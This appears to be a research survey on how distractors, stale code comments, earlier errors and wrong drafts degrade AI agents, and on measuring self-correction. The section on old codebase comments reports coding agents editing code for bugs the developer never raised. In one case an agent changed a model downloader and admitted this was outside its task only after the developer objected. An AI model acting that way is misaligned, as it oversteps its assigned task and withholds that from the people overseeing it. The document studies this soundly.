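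The researchers had a language model write the noise, using a prompt they had refined to reduce the performance of OpenAI's o3 as much as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. They used the same prompt for all 24 models, with four attempts per task. The average score fell by 20.8 per cent. On τ²-bench, which supplies the airline and retail tasks, GPT-5.2's success rate was 81 per cent without noise, 72 per cent with user noise and 61 per cent with tool noise. Because the researchers searched for noise that reduces performance, these results are better as a stress test than as a forecast of errors in ordinary use.

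Of these kinds of noise, irrelevant information fits the definition of a distractor most clearly. Much of the other noise isn't distraction, because a failed call withholds information and a contradictory instruction may change what counts as the right result. Wang and colleagues found that irrelevant text in tool results was one of the milder kinds of tool noise, while failed calls did the most damage.

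Irrelevant information from the user lowered the average success rate by about 15 points on airline tasks, 10 on in-store tasks and 8 on retail tasks, but raised it by about 4 points on delivery tasks. These averages cover the 16 or 17 model configurations in the detailed results. On delivery tasks, 15 of the 17 configurations did at least as well with the irrelevant information as without it, and o3's success rate rose from 39 to 56 per cent. Changes of topic also raised most of the delivery scores, so the delivery scores without any distractor may have been unusually low.

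These detailed results need some caution. On the airline tasks, each of the 16 configurations has exactly the same score with limit-probing questions as with no noise. Since repeated runs typically varied by about 2 points, this is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The noise may never have reached the agents, or someone may have copied the wrong column.

Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise appeared, and most models did worst when it came in the middle of a task. They suggest this is because an agent is more cautious at the start and has fewer choices left at the end. This is another reason to vary where the old invoice appears.

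### Losing count during a long task

An agent on a long task often has to keep track of a value, such as the number of records it has processed. Serval (2026) tested this in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* with a ledger of 400 records, sent one at a time to Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. Each record contained a short code, two whole numbers and a random token. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the token. If it had seen the code before, it had to report a duplicate instead. Its replies stayed in the transcript.

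Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 20 runs on each of two machines, a total of 16,000 steps. Serval then put a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before every record. The count went wrong in all 20 runs on each machine and rarely recovered. On the second machine, 5,072 of 8,000 replies contained the wrong count. The error rate for the code and sum, however, was 0.58 per cent with the block and 0.77 per cent without it. A single combined score would not have shown this difference.

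Prompt length is an unlikely explanation. Each block disappeared from the prompt after its step, so at step 100 the typical prompt was only about 800 tokens longer than before. The block's irrelevance doesn't seem to be the cause either. When Serval replaced the block with a list of the codes already seen, the model missed fewer duplicates, but the count again failed in every run, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. A list in the same format with codes that never appeared in the ledger was about as harmful as the real list.

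The model seems to calculate each count from the previous one in the transcript. When Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts by 10, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. Inserting text between counts might disrupt this process whether or not the text is useful, though the experiments don't establish the mechanism. Retrieved notes could therefore help an agent with one part of a task but harm its performance on another, so testers should score each part separately.

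Serval also tested whether reminders could fix the count. In new runs of 200 steps with the irrelevant block, the count failed in 15 of 20. It failed in none when an exact reminder of the last correct count came before each record, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of 15 runs that made an error, 8 recovered for at least five steps, and 4 of those later went wrong again.

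The reminder works only if the harness has the right value. For a simple count, the harness could write the number itself instead of asking the model for it. This would be harder for something like a list of customers who have agreed to a refund, since the agent has to read their messages to find out. The study tested added text on only one small model and one artificial task, so larger models, or the same model with thinking on, may keep count better.

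### Old comments in a codebase

The studies above added distractors on purpose, but *Agent Distraction* (Saccone and Garikapati, 2026) examined distractors that were already in the code. The researchers analysed records of hundreds of millions of steps taken by coding agents that thousands of Google engineers used. Programmers often leave TODO or FIXME comments that give a bug report's number, and many of these comments remain long after the bug was fixed. By comparing the comments with the bug reports and the user's request, the researchers could automatically identify an agent's detours from that request.

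Of the sessions in which an agent read files, 13 per cent included at least one such comment. The agents acted on the comment in 6 per cent of encounters and otherwise ignored it. In 83 per cent of the cases where they acted, the developer hadn't asked about that bug. If each affected session contained one encounter, agents would have acted on a bug the developer hadn't asked about in 0.13 × 0.06 × 0.83, or about 1 in 150, of the file-reading sessions.

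About 41 per cent of these unprompted detours concerned bugs that someone had already fixed or closed as obsolete. Another 57 per cent concerned open bugs. In 39 per cent of those, or about 22 per cent of all unprompted detours, the agent edited code for a bug the developer hadn't mentioned instead of just looking it up. One agent searched for information on a bug and changed the code of a model downloader. It admitted that this was outside its task only when the developer objected.

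Some unprompted detours are relevant to the task. An agent investigating a crash may look up an open bug because it could explain the crash, even if the developer didn't know about the bug. The automatic method would count this as a detour.

#### What the regression can establish

Sessions with an unprompted detour had 70 per cent more steps, 77 per cent more tokens and 105 per cent more waiting time. Saccone and Garikapati calculated these figures using regression, a statistical method that let them compare sessions while adjusting for the developer, the complexity of the codebase, the type of task, the class of model, the number of files read, the length of the first prompt and the step at which the comment appeared.

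Even with these adjustments, the detours may not have caused all of the extra work, because two tasks of the same type can differ greatly in difficulty. An agent looking for an obscure bug will search more widely, follow up more comments and take longer than one looking for an easy bug, even if following up the comments adds little work. A session that lasts longer for any other reason also gives the agent more opportunities for a detour.

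The adjustment for files read could bias the result in the other direction. If an agent reads five more files because of a detour, those files are part of the detour's effect, and comparing that session only with others that read as many files hides some of the effect. The true increase could therefore be higher or lower than 70 per cent. The p-values (below 0.0001) make chance an unlikely explanation, but they don't account for these biases.

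The regression does show that sessions with detours tend to take more steps, which is useful for deciding which transcripts to inspect. The transcripts also show that agents used some steps to look up irrelevant bugs. To measure how many steps the distractors add overall, Google would need an experiment. Whenever an agent was about to read a file with an unrelated TODO comment, the harness could hide the comment in a random half of cases. The researchers would then compare all the sessions in the two halves, including those in which the agent ignored the comment. If about 5 per cent of encounters led to a detour and each detour caused 70 per cent more steps, the average difference would be about 3.5 per cent, which is small but easy to detect with millions of sessions.

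#### Cleaning up the comments

Google used other agents to remove outdated code comments. The agents searched the codebases for comments that referred to bugs marked as fixed or obsolete. A comment could still be useful after its bug was closed, so the agents also checked the history of the bug, the file and later changes to the code, sometimes going back years. They proposed deleting a comment only if these checks confirmed that it was obsolete, and a person reviewed each proposal. In six months, the agents removed thousands of comments, and reviewers accepted more than 95 per cent of the proposals.

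Saccone and Garikapati don't report whether later sessions became shorter. If Google had cleaned up its projects in random order, comparing the cleaned projects with those still waiting would have shown how much time the old comments added.

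## Testing whether an agent's earlier errors cause new ones

Much of a long transcript is the agent's own work, including its mistakes. Rereading these mistakes at every step may cause the agent to make more, an effect called self-conditioning. Ordinary transcripts can't show whether this happens, because the same difficulty could cause both the early and later mistakes.

Suppose the invoice agent works through the folders of 50 suppliers, and the runs with more errors in the first 25 folders also have more errors in the last 25. The early errors may have caused the later ones, or those runs may have had worse scans or more confusing file names throughout. If the folders were harder, the agent would have done badly in the second half regardless of what its transcript contained.

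Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake. They estimate that roughly 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, 33 per cent on WebShop and 48 per cent on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. In one WebShop run, the agent repeatedly rephrased its search and paged through irrelevant results. But an agent would do the same if the product were very hard to find, so these percentages measure only how common the pattern is among failures.

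An agent's new errors may come from its earlier errors or from the difficulty of the task. To separate these causes, the experimenter writes the earlier part of the transcript and gives the model the same task twice, once with a history of correct answers and once with errors at chosen steps. The model then takes the next step in each version. This is a paired test in which the earlier errors are the distractor and the task is equally hard in both versions.

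The scoring has to distinguish a new error from an old one carried forward. If the agent's running total is 160 when it should be 100, and the next invoice is for 20, an answer of 180 is wrong although the addition is right. Marking it as a new mistake would count the first error twice. Serval's model carried a falsified count forward in every run, so it inherited an error but did not necessarily make a new one.

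### Errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues used a task with very easy steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives a word, adds its number to a running sum, and replies with only the new sum. The model doesn't have to plan or know facts, so a failure must come from carrying out the steps.

All but the two smallest models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn, but with thinking turned off, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. If the chance of getting each turn right were a constant *p*, the chance of getting *t* turns right in a row would be *p*^*t*. At 99 per cent accuracy per turn, half the runs would still be faultless after about 69 turns, and a drop to half by turn 15 implies an average of about 95.5 per cent. But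 the accuracy of individual turns fell as the task went on.

The fall could be due to the longer prompt or to the errors in it. To tell them apart, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with replies in the same format that had a chosen error rate, and measured accuracy at turn 100:

- loss from length = accuracy at turn 1 − accuracy at turn 100 after a faultless history
- loss from earlier errors = accuracy at turn 100 after a faultless history − accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors.

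Suppose a model's accuracy were 99 per cent on a short prompt, 90 per cent after a long faultless history, and 60 per cent after an equally long history containing errors. Length would then account for 9 points of the drop and the earlier errors for 30. The faultless history is an even better control than neutral filler, because it differs from the other history only in whether the sums are right.

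Accuracy fell both as tasks got longer and as histories contained more errors. Length affected larger models less, and three with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell steadily as the injected error rate rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training models to predict likely text, since a series of wrong sums is most likely to be followed by another wrong sum.

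Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) note in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* that the experiment had no files or databases for the errors to change. The experiment therefore shows how errors in the transcript affect the agent, but not what happens when the world state is also wrong.

#### Thinking removed the effect

With thinking turned on, Qwen3 models were about equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the error rate in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task rather than continue the pattern in the prompt. They also suggest that removing the thinking from earlier turns may help, because the model then works out each turn afresh.

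Their test of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting doesn't settle which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step still self-conditioned, but they hadn't had the thinking models' training, and their earlier reasoning, unlike the thinking models', stayed in the prompt. The researchers kept it there because removing it made the models stop reasoning.

The paper counts a turn as correct if it correctly updates the previous sum, even if that sum is wrong. But the researchers found that the models' thinking didn't refer back to earlier answers, which suggests that the models added up all the numbers from the start. A model that did this after a wrong sum would reach the true total and fail by the paper's definition. Either the models did use the previous sum, or the scoring for this test accepted the true total. Anyone repeating the experiment should decide in advance which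 answer counts as right, and record how often the model gives the other one.

Asking a model to recheck its previous sum before each step was less effective than thinking. It helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks filled up their prompts sooner and accuracy then fell sharply. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. Showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns worked better, although this shortens the prompt as well as removing earlier errors. This method can be used only because the task needs nothing from earlier turns except the last sum.

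### A wrong draft of the same problem

In the running-sum task, the errors are wrong answers to earlier questions. An agent that retries a failed task instead sees a wrong answer to the question it is still trying to solve. Cheng and colleagues tested this second case with 11 models and 8 sets of problems. Four sets came from maths competitions (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025). The others were GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), CRUXEval-I (reasoning about code) and the Game of 24, a number puzzle.

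For each set, the researchers first ran the open-weight models without a draft and picked the three best. They used wrong solutions from these three as the drafts, so a model was often given another model's mistake instead of its own. GPT-OSS-20B was never among the three. They prompted each model to check the draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, and declare the draft correct or incorrect. The model then had to give a correct solution and could reuse sound ideas from the draft.

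The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models. The researchers tested GPT-5 and the Gemini models only on the competition problems, to save money.

| Model | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 95.0 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | – | – | – |
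| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 79.5 | 56.7 | 51.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 77.3 | 56.9 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 78.5 | 43.4 | 25.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 78.3 | 41.6 | 39.3 |

The researchers kept only problems that the three best models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, with at least two correct and two wrong answers. That left 10 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and between 13 and 21 in each of the other competition sets. Each model answered each problem 16 times, but the AIME 2024 results still cover only 10 different problems. The paper's 95 per cent intervals for AIME 2024 mostly stay within 2.5 points of the score, which is far too narrow for a conclusion about competition maths in general. Losses would also be smaller on a typical mix of problems.

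The effect also appears on larger test sets. One wrong draft lowered every open model's score by at least 20 points on 653 Game of 24 puzzles and 569 MMLU-Redux questions. The evidence is much weaker for the strongest models. GPT-5 lost one answer in 160 on AIME 2024. It lost about 6 points on each of the 2025 competitions and gained 1 point on HMMT 2024, so its average loss was probably small but not zero.

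#### What the missing control could explain

The study has no neutral draft of the same length, so it can't show how much of the loss comes from the longer prompt. The nearest comparison is a correct draft. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B scored 73.1 per cent with a correct draft, 51.9 with no draft and 17.5 with a wrong one, so the draft's content clearly matters a lot. But a correct draft contains the answer, and that benefit could hide some harm from length. Pakhomov and colleagues controlled for length in their own experiments by comparing a note that gave the right value with an empty note of matched length in the same place.

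The instruction to check the draft also matters. When Cheng and colleagues removed it, GPT-OSS-20B's score on AIME 2024 with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 41.3 per cent. The wrong draft therefore lowered the score by 34 points with the instruction and 11 without it. GPT-OSS-120B also did better on these problems without the instruction, but the two larger Nemotron and Qwen3 models changed little. On the Game of 24, removing the instruction didn't help GPT-OSS-20B. The study's most dramatic figure thus partly reflects how this model responds to a particular checking procedure, and quoting it as the effect of a failed attempt alone would be misleading.

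#### Measuring resemblance to the draft

A model could do worse with a draft simply because checking it takes effort. To test whether the draft also shapes the new solution, the researchers used the Game of 24, where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers with arithmetic, using each number once. Each solution can be written as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. The tree edit distance between two solutions is the smallest number of nodes that must be added, removed or relabeled to turn one tree into the other.

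For example, a wrong draft for the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5 is (5 − 1) × (4 − 2), which makes 8. The correct solution (5 − 1) × (4 + 2) has a distance of 1 from the draft because only one sign differs. Another correct solution, 4 × (5 + 2 − 1), is several changes away.

Solutions written after reading a wrong draft were more similar to that draft than solutions written without one. This was true even when the researchers deleted the permission to reuse ideas from the draft, so the models weren't just following that instruction. As the example shows, a solution similar to the draft can be right. Similarity therefore shows that the draft influences the form of the next attempt, but accuracy scores are needed to show that this influence does harm.

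#### Labelling the draft as wrong

If the models simply failed to notice the errors, telling them the draft was wrong should solve the problem. The researchers changed the prompt to say repeatedly that the draft was wrong and to warn against copying its final answer. Nemotron-32B recovered much of its loss on AIME 2024, rising from 67.5 to 76.9 per cent. GPT-OSS-20B stayed at 17.5, and GPT-OSS-120B fell further, from 43.8 to 25.0. On the Game of 24, solutions still resembled the drafts.

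MMLU-Redux was an exception, because five of the six models scored higher with a wrong draft labelled as wrong than with no draft. Its questions are multiple-choice, so a reliable label lets the model rule out one of a few options, whereas a label on a failed competition proof rules out only one of a vast number of possible answers.

The researchers also looked at the answers in which the model had correctly said the draft was wrong. On these answers, Nemotron-7B scored 83.1 per cent on AIME 2025, well above the 67.8 per cent it scored without a draft. GPT-OSS-20B scored 28.5 per cent on AIME 2024, well below its 51.9 per cent without a draft. This comparison favours the models, because they are more likely to spot an error on problems they find easier. GPT-OSS-20B's low score is therefore good evidence that spotting the error wasn't enough for it to recover on those problems. On the Game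 of 24, however, GPT-OSS-20B recovered completely.

#### Repeated refinement

In another experiment, GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly read its previous answer, right or wrong, and wrote a new one. Its accuracy gradually declined. For comparison, the model answered the problem several times independently, so errors in one attempt couldn't affect the others, and the researchers took the most common answer. Accuracy then rose steadily with the number of answers.

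GPT-OSS-20B was one of the models most affected by wrong drafts, so its decline shows what can happen in a loop but isn't a typical result. Majority voting isn't always a good alternative either. In the running-sum task, it helped Gemma 3 12B only slightly, far less than step-by-step reasoning did.

#### Two partial remedies

Cheng and colleagues tried cleaning the draft before the model used it. In one version, the model revises the draft and then solves the problem with the revised draft in the prompt. In the other, it writes a general strategy without seeing the draft, uses the strategy to pick out the draft's sound steps, and solves the problem with only those steps. Neither version's final prompt includes the instruction to check, so the fair comparison is with an uncleaned draft that also lacks the instruction. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

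| Problems and model | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check | Wrong draft, not told to check | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 52.5 | 53.1 |
| GPQA, GPT-OSS-20B | 47.0 | 16.9 | 26.7 | 33.3 | 43.7 |
| GPQA, Nemotron-32B | 66.8 | 49.4 | 39.4 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-32B | 57.6 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 27.0 | 58.4 |
| CRUXEval-I, Qwen3-32B | 75.8 | 54.9 | 54.0 | 65.4 | 62.9 |

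Filtering usually worked better, probably because the strategy comes from a prompt that doesn't contain the error. On AIME 2024, though, two-thirds of GPT-OSS-20B's apparent recovery came from dropping the instruction to check. In most cases, filtering only restored the accuracy the model had without a draft, and it took three model calls. Filtering is worth the extra calls only if it is more accurate than a fresh attempt. It was for Nemotron-32B on HMMT 2025 (92.0 per cent against 80.4), but that set has only 21 problems.

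The other remedy was training. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. In examples with a correct draft, the model confirmed it and reused the answer. In examples with a wrong draft, the model found the error and then solved the problem as if the draft weren't there. Accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 per cent on AIME 2024 but by only 2 to 7 points on the other three competitions. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers raised accuracy by 2 to 5 points.

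The fine-tuning also made the model 22 to 28 points worse at using correct drafts. If training gains *g* points on wrong drafts and loses *l* points on correct ones, it helps overall only when the share of wrong drafts exceeds *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*). For AIME 2024, this threshold is 22.5 ÷ (23.1 + 22.5), or 49 per cent. For AIME 2025, where the gain was 1.9 points and the loss 24.5, the threshold is 93 per cent.

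### Recovering from one altered step

A failed draft is a complete solution that ends in a wrong answer. Other experiments alter one step in a correct solution and have the model finish it, which lets researchers compare different kinds of error.

In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models partly finished solutions to GSM8K problems, each altered in one of five ways, with 100 problems for each kind of change. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost compared with when they finished the unaltered solutions.

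| Change to the solution | Average loss, 13 models | Loss, Gemma 3 4B | Loss, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18.0 | 56 | 7 |
| Different units, such as seconds for minutes | 8.6 | 11 | 8 |
| False equation credited to the problem's author | 2.8 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Unnecessary extra text | 0.4 | −2 | 0 |

Wrong results harmed small models the most and had little effect on most large ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did no worse, and in one published example Gemini described the error as a typo and recalculated. Errors of this kind, such as 9 × 4 = 15, are easy to detect because the model only has to redo a written-out calculation.

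The smaller losses should be interpreted with some caution. Many of the questions don't say which units the answer should be in, as Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge, so some answers marked wrong after a change of units may have been reasonable. The extra text also left the original solution in place, including the final answer, and in the published example about Rachel's age, the added sentences even repeat that answer. The last row of the table therefore can't show whether models resist irrelevant text.

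In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to errors inserted into their own unfinished answers. Seven models each wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then inserted an error, for instance by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued from there. On GSM8K, the errors lowered DeepSeek R1's score from 96.4 to 89.3 per cent, Llama 3.3 70B's from 96.4 to 43.1, and Command R7B's from 88.0 to 10.8.

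QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, scored 66.4 per cent when continuing its own altered text but only 24.0 per cent when continuing another model's. It seems to have started its usual self-checking only when the preceding text was in its own style. Silver and colleagues warn that their inserted errors may be easier to spot than a model's natural mistakes, so models could recover less well from real ones.

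#### Hard tasks and easy ones

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, compared tasks of different difficulty. They took a model's correct solutions, altered one step in each, cut off everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of cases on GSM8K, 22.3 per cent on MMLU and 40.9 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

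The kind of error differed between these sets, but that explains little of the gap. Altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5 per cent of cases on a multistep arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9 per cent on GSM8K. Misleading statements inserted into GSM8K solutions led to wrong answers in 6.5 per cent of cases. On easy problems, the model apparently reaches the answer without relying on the altered step. Some of the rise on hard tasks may be chance, since a model is also more likely to fail a hard problem when rerun without an inserted error. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, carried fewer errors through to its answers.

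A model's recovery rate depends heavily on how the experimenter makes the errors, even on a single benchmark. Jia and Mu found that Gemma-2-9B almost always recovered on GSM8K, but in Silver and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, the larger Gemma 2 27B fell from 90.8 to 12.1 per cent. A number altered by a fixed rule may have little effect on the rest of the solution, whereas a language model asked to insert an error can choose one that has a large effect.

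### Why thinking cured one effect and not the other

Thinking removed self-conditioning in the running-sum task, but in the contextual drag experiments wrong drafts lowered accuracy even though the models were thinking. The choice of models doesn't explain the difference, because both studies tested Qwen3 models with thinking turned on. Both studies also removed old thinking from the prompt, so leftover thinking doesn't explain the difference either.

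The tasks differ in several other ways. In the running-sum task, only the last of the earlier totals bears on the current answer, and the model can ignore it by adding up the numbers again. In the draft task, the model is told to study a draft that gives a wrong answer to the problem it has to solve, with an argument for that answer. The running-sum errors were also artificial, while the drafts contained mistakes made by strong models. Each addition was easy, but good models often failed the draft problems.

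The most likely reason is that the draft answers the same question. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers to the current question as if the model had already given them, usually with no argument. On 43 problems about shapes, this lowered the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by an average of 37 per cent, even though Gemini was allowed some thinking. A wrong answer can therefore lower accuracy without a worked solution or an instruction to check it.

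Models lost more accuracy when a wrong answer was repeated. Three small open models lost 10 to 42 per cent of their accuracy after one wrong answer and 24 to 62 per cent after the same answer had appeared five times. In a separate test with four-option questions, 75 to 99 per cent of the models' wrong answers matched the inserted one after ten repetitions. About a third would have matched if the models had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

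The evidence on whether errors do more harm on harder problems is mixed. Jia and Mu's results suggest that an error does more harm when the model can't easily find the answer another way. But Nam and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a model solved a question on its own and how often it solved it after seeing wrong answers. Silver and colleagues found that models recovered a larger share of their normal accuracy on competition maths than on the easier GSM8K. Their 100-token openings may cover most of a short GSM8K solution but only the start of a longer competition solution, which would leave more room to recover.

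No study has yet varied these factors one at a time, but a tester could do so with the invoice agent. Before the agent totals a supplier's invoices, the transcript would contain one of the following:

- a wrong total for a different supplier
- a wrong total for the same supplier, without any working
- the same wrong total with the full calculation that led to it
- neutral filler as long as that calculation.

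For each version with a wrong total, the tester also needs one with the correct total. If errors about another supplier lower accuracy, the agent is self-conditioning. If only errors about the same supplier do, the problem is contextual drag, and comparing the versions with and without working shows how much the working adds to it. Running every version with and without an instruction to check earlier work would show whether the instruction helps the agent or, as with GPT-OSS-20B, makes it worse. The tester should repeat the test with thinking turned on and off, using some folders that the agent nearly always gets right and others that it often gets wrong.

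## Measuring detection and repair, and calculating whether a loop helps

When an agent checks and revises its answers, it makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. The loop's final accuracy shows only the net result. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 answered 200 GSM8K questions and then reviewed its answers without outside feedback. The number of right answers fell from 191 to 183. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that very different behaviour could produce these totals. GPT-4 may have spoiled 8 right answers and repaired nothing, or spoiled 17 and repaired all 9 of the wrong ones.

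Huang and colleagues concluded that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying sometimes made them less accurate. To find out why a particular loop fails, a tester has to measure its stages separately.

### Measuring each stage

The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that one round of the loop corrects, and the spoil rate is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. To measure them, the tester saves every answer before and after the round, scores both by the same rule and sorts the items into four groups by whether the answer was right or wrong each time. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, did this for 29 open-weight models. These are the counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K.

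| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong before | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The model repaired 381 of its 1,089 wrong answers, a repair rate of 35.0 per cent, and spoiled 44 of its 230 right answers, a spoil rate of 19.1 per cent. The overall rise in accuracy, from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent, does not show these losses. The starting score is also far below what this model normally gets on GSM8K, so the second round may mostly have made up for a poor first prompt.

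Detection needs its own test, because the repair rate combines noticing an error with fixing it. The tester gives the checker a set of saved answers, some right and some wrong, and records which ones it flags without letting it revise them. If the agent revises only the answers it flags, then

repair rate = share of wrong answers flagged × share of those that the revision makes right

spoil rate = share of right answers flagged × share of those that the revision makes wrong.

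An agent that flags 60 per cent of its wrong totals and fixes half of those has a repair rate of 30 per cent. If it also flags 10 per cent of its right totals and spoils half of those, its spoil rate is 5 per cent. The share fixed should be measured only on errors that the agent flagged itself. If the agent were told about every error, the measurement would include errors it can't detect, which may also be harder to fix.

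To find out whether a distractor affects the check, the tester should give the agent the same saved answers with and without the distractor in the prompt. If the agent writes new first answers for each version, the distracted version will contain different errors, and a lower repair rate might only mean that those errors are harder to fix. Some answers also change on a second attempt even without a review. Comparing the results with a control run, in which the agent answers the question again without seeing its first answer or a critique, shows how many repairs are due to the review.

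The harness can affect these rates too. In Zhang's data, OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers out of 1,319 both before and after revision, with no repairs and no spoiled answers. The harness had kept the original answer 1,301 times, 869 because the model chose to keep it and 432 by default. The spoil rate of zero is therefore weak evidence of the model's judgement. Phi-4-reasoning-plus repaired 27 answers and spoiled 31, but about half of its first answers came from reasoning cut off by the token limit, so some of the changes may reflect where the reasoning stopped.

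### What later studies found

The 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* found no earlier work in which prompting a model to criticise its own answers succeeded on general tasks. It did find that self-correction succeeded with reliable outside feedback or large-scale fine-tuning. Later results are more mixed. In Zhang's study, one round of revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, but for only 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

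Stronger models don't always benefit from repeated revision. In *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, Liu and Meng (2026) tested it on two sets of maths problems and one of commonsense questions. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, and stayed level for o4-mini. These three models had spoil rates below 0.5 per cent. The other models, including GPT-5, lost accuracy. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before changing it, its spoil rate fell from 2 per cent to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. Since the model was no longer spoiling correct answers, the small gain means that it was still repairing almost nothing.

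The wording of the request also matters in other studies. Zhang gave 11 models the same first answers to BoolQ questions with five different instructions to revise, and all five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction did the least harm, and more forceful encouragement to switch answers produced more spoiled answers than repairs. A published repair or spoil rate therefore applies only to the instruction used to measure it, and a tester who changes the instruction has to measure both rates again.

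### Errors that models miss in their own work

A model may fail to correct an error because it can't recognise it, or because it doesn't check its own text for errors. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these explanations by putting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then had to continue. The errors ranged in difficulty from statements like "1 + 1 is 3" to mistakes in long mathematical solutions.

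Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message).

For example, a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 55.6 per cent of altered GSM8K problems when the user made the error, and 36.3 per cent when the error was its own. Its blind spot, the proportional drop between the two, was 1 − 36.3 ÷ 55.6, or about 35 per cent. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Reasoning models had a small or even negative blind spot, probably because their training data contains many examples of self-correction. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot of the models without reasoning training by 89.3 per cent on average.

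The 64.5 per cent figure isn't an estimate of how many errors models could fix in normal use, because the experimenter inserted the errors. Tsui also collected errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same models saw these errors in a user's message, they caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. The models may have been unable to recognise the rest wherever they appeared. Because every item in the benchmark contains an error, these tests measure how often "Wait" leads to a repair, but not how often it would make a model abandon a right answer.

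#### The same claim under different labels

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent is more likely to flag a wrong claim if the harness presents it as coming from a source other than the agent's own thoughts. They inserted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 into the agent's earlier thoughts and kept only tasks in which the agent carried on without correcting it. Then they asked the agent to audit its reasoning. In the baseline, the claim appeared only in the agent's thoughts. In four other versions, an exact copy also appeared as a user message, a user message beginning with "Wait", a calculator result, or an entry in a memory block. Another language model judged whether the agent had explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

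The study covered nine models in 12 settings, each a combination of model and task type, with 30 tasks per setting. The table shows the percentage of wrong claims flagged in seven of the settings. BBH stands for BIG-Bench Hard.

| Model and task | Thought only | Plain user message | Tool result | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0 | 93 | 27 | 77 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0 | 60 | 3 | 87 |
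| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17 | 43 | 43 | 70 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40 | 90 | 87 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53 | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, BBH logic | 67 | 73 | 83 | 80 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77 | 93 | 80 | 93 |

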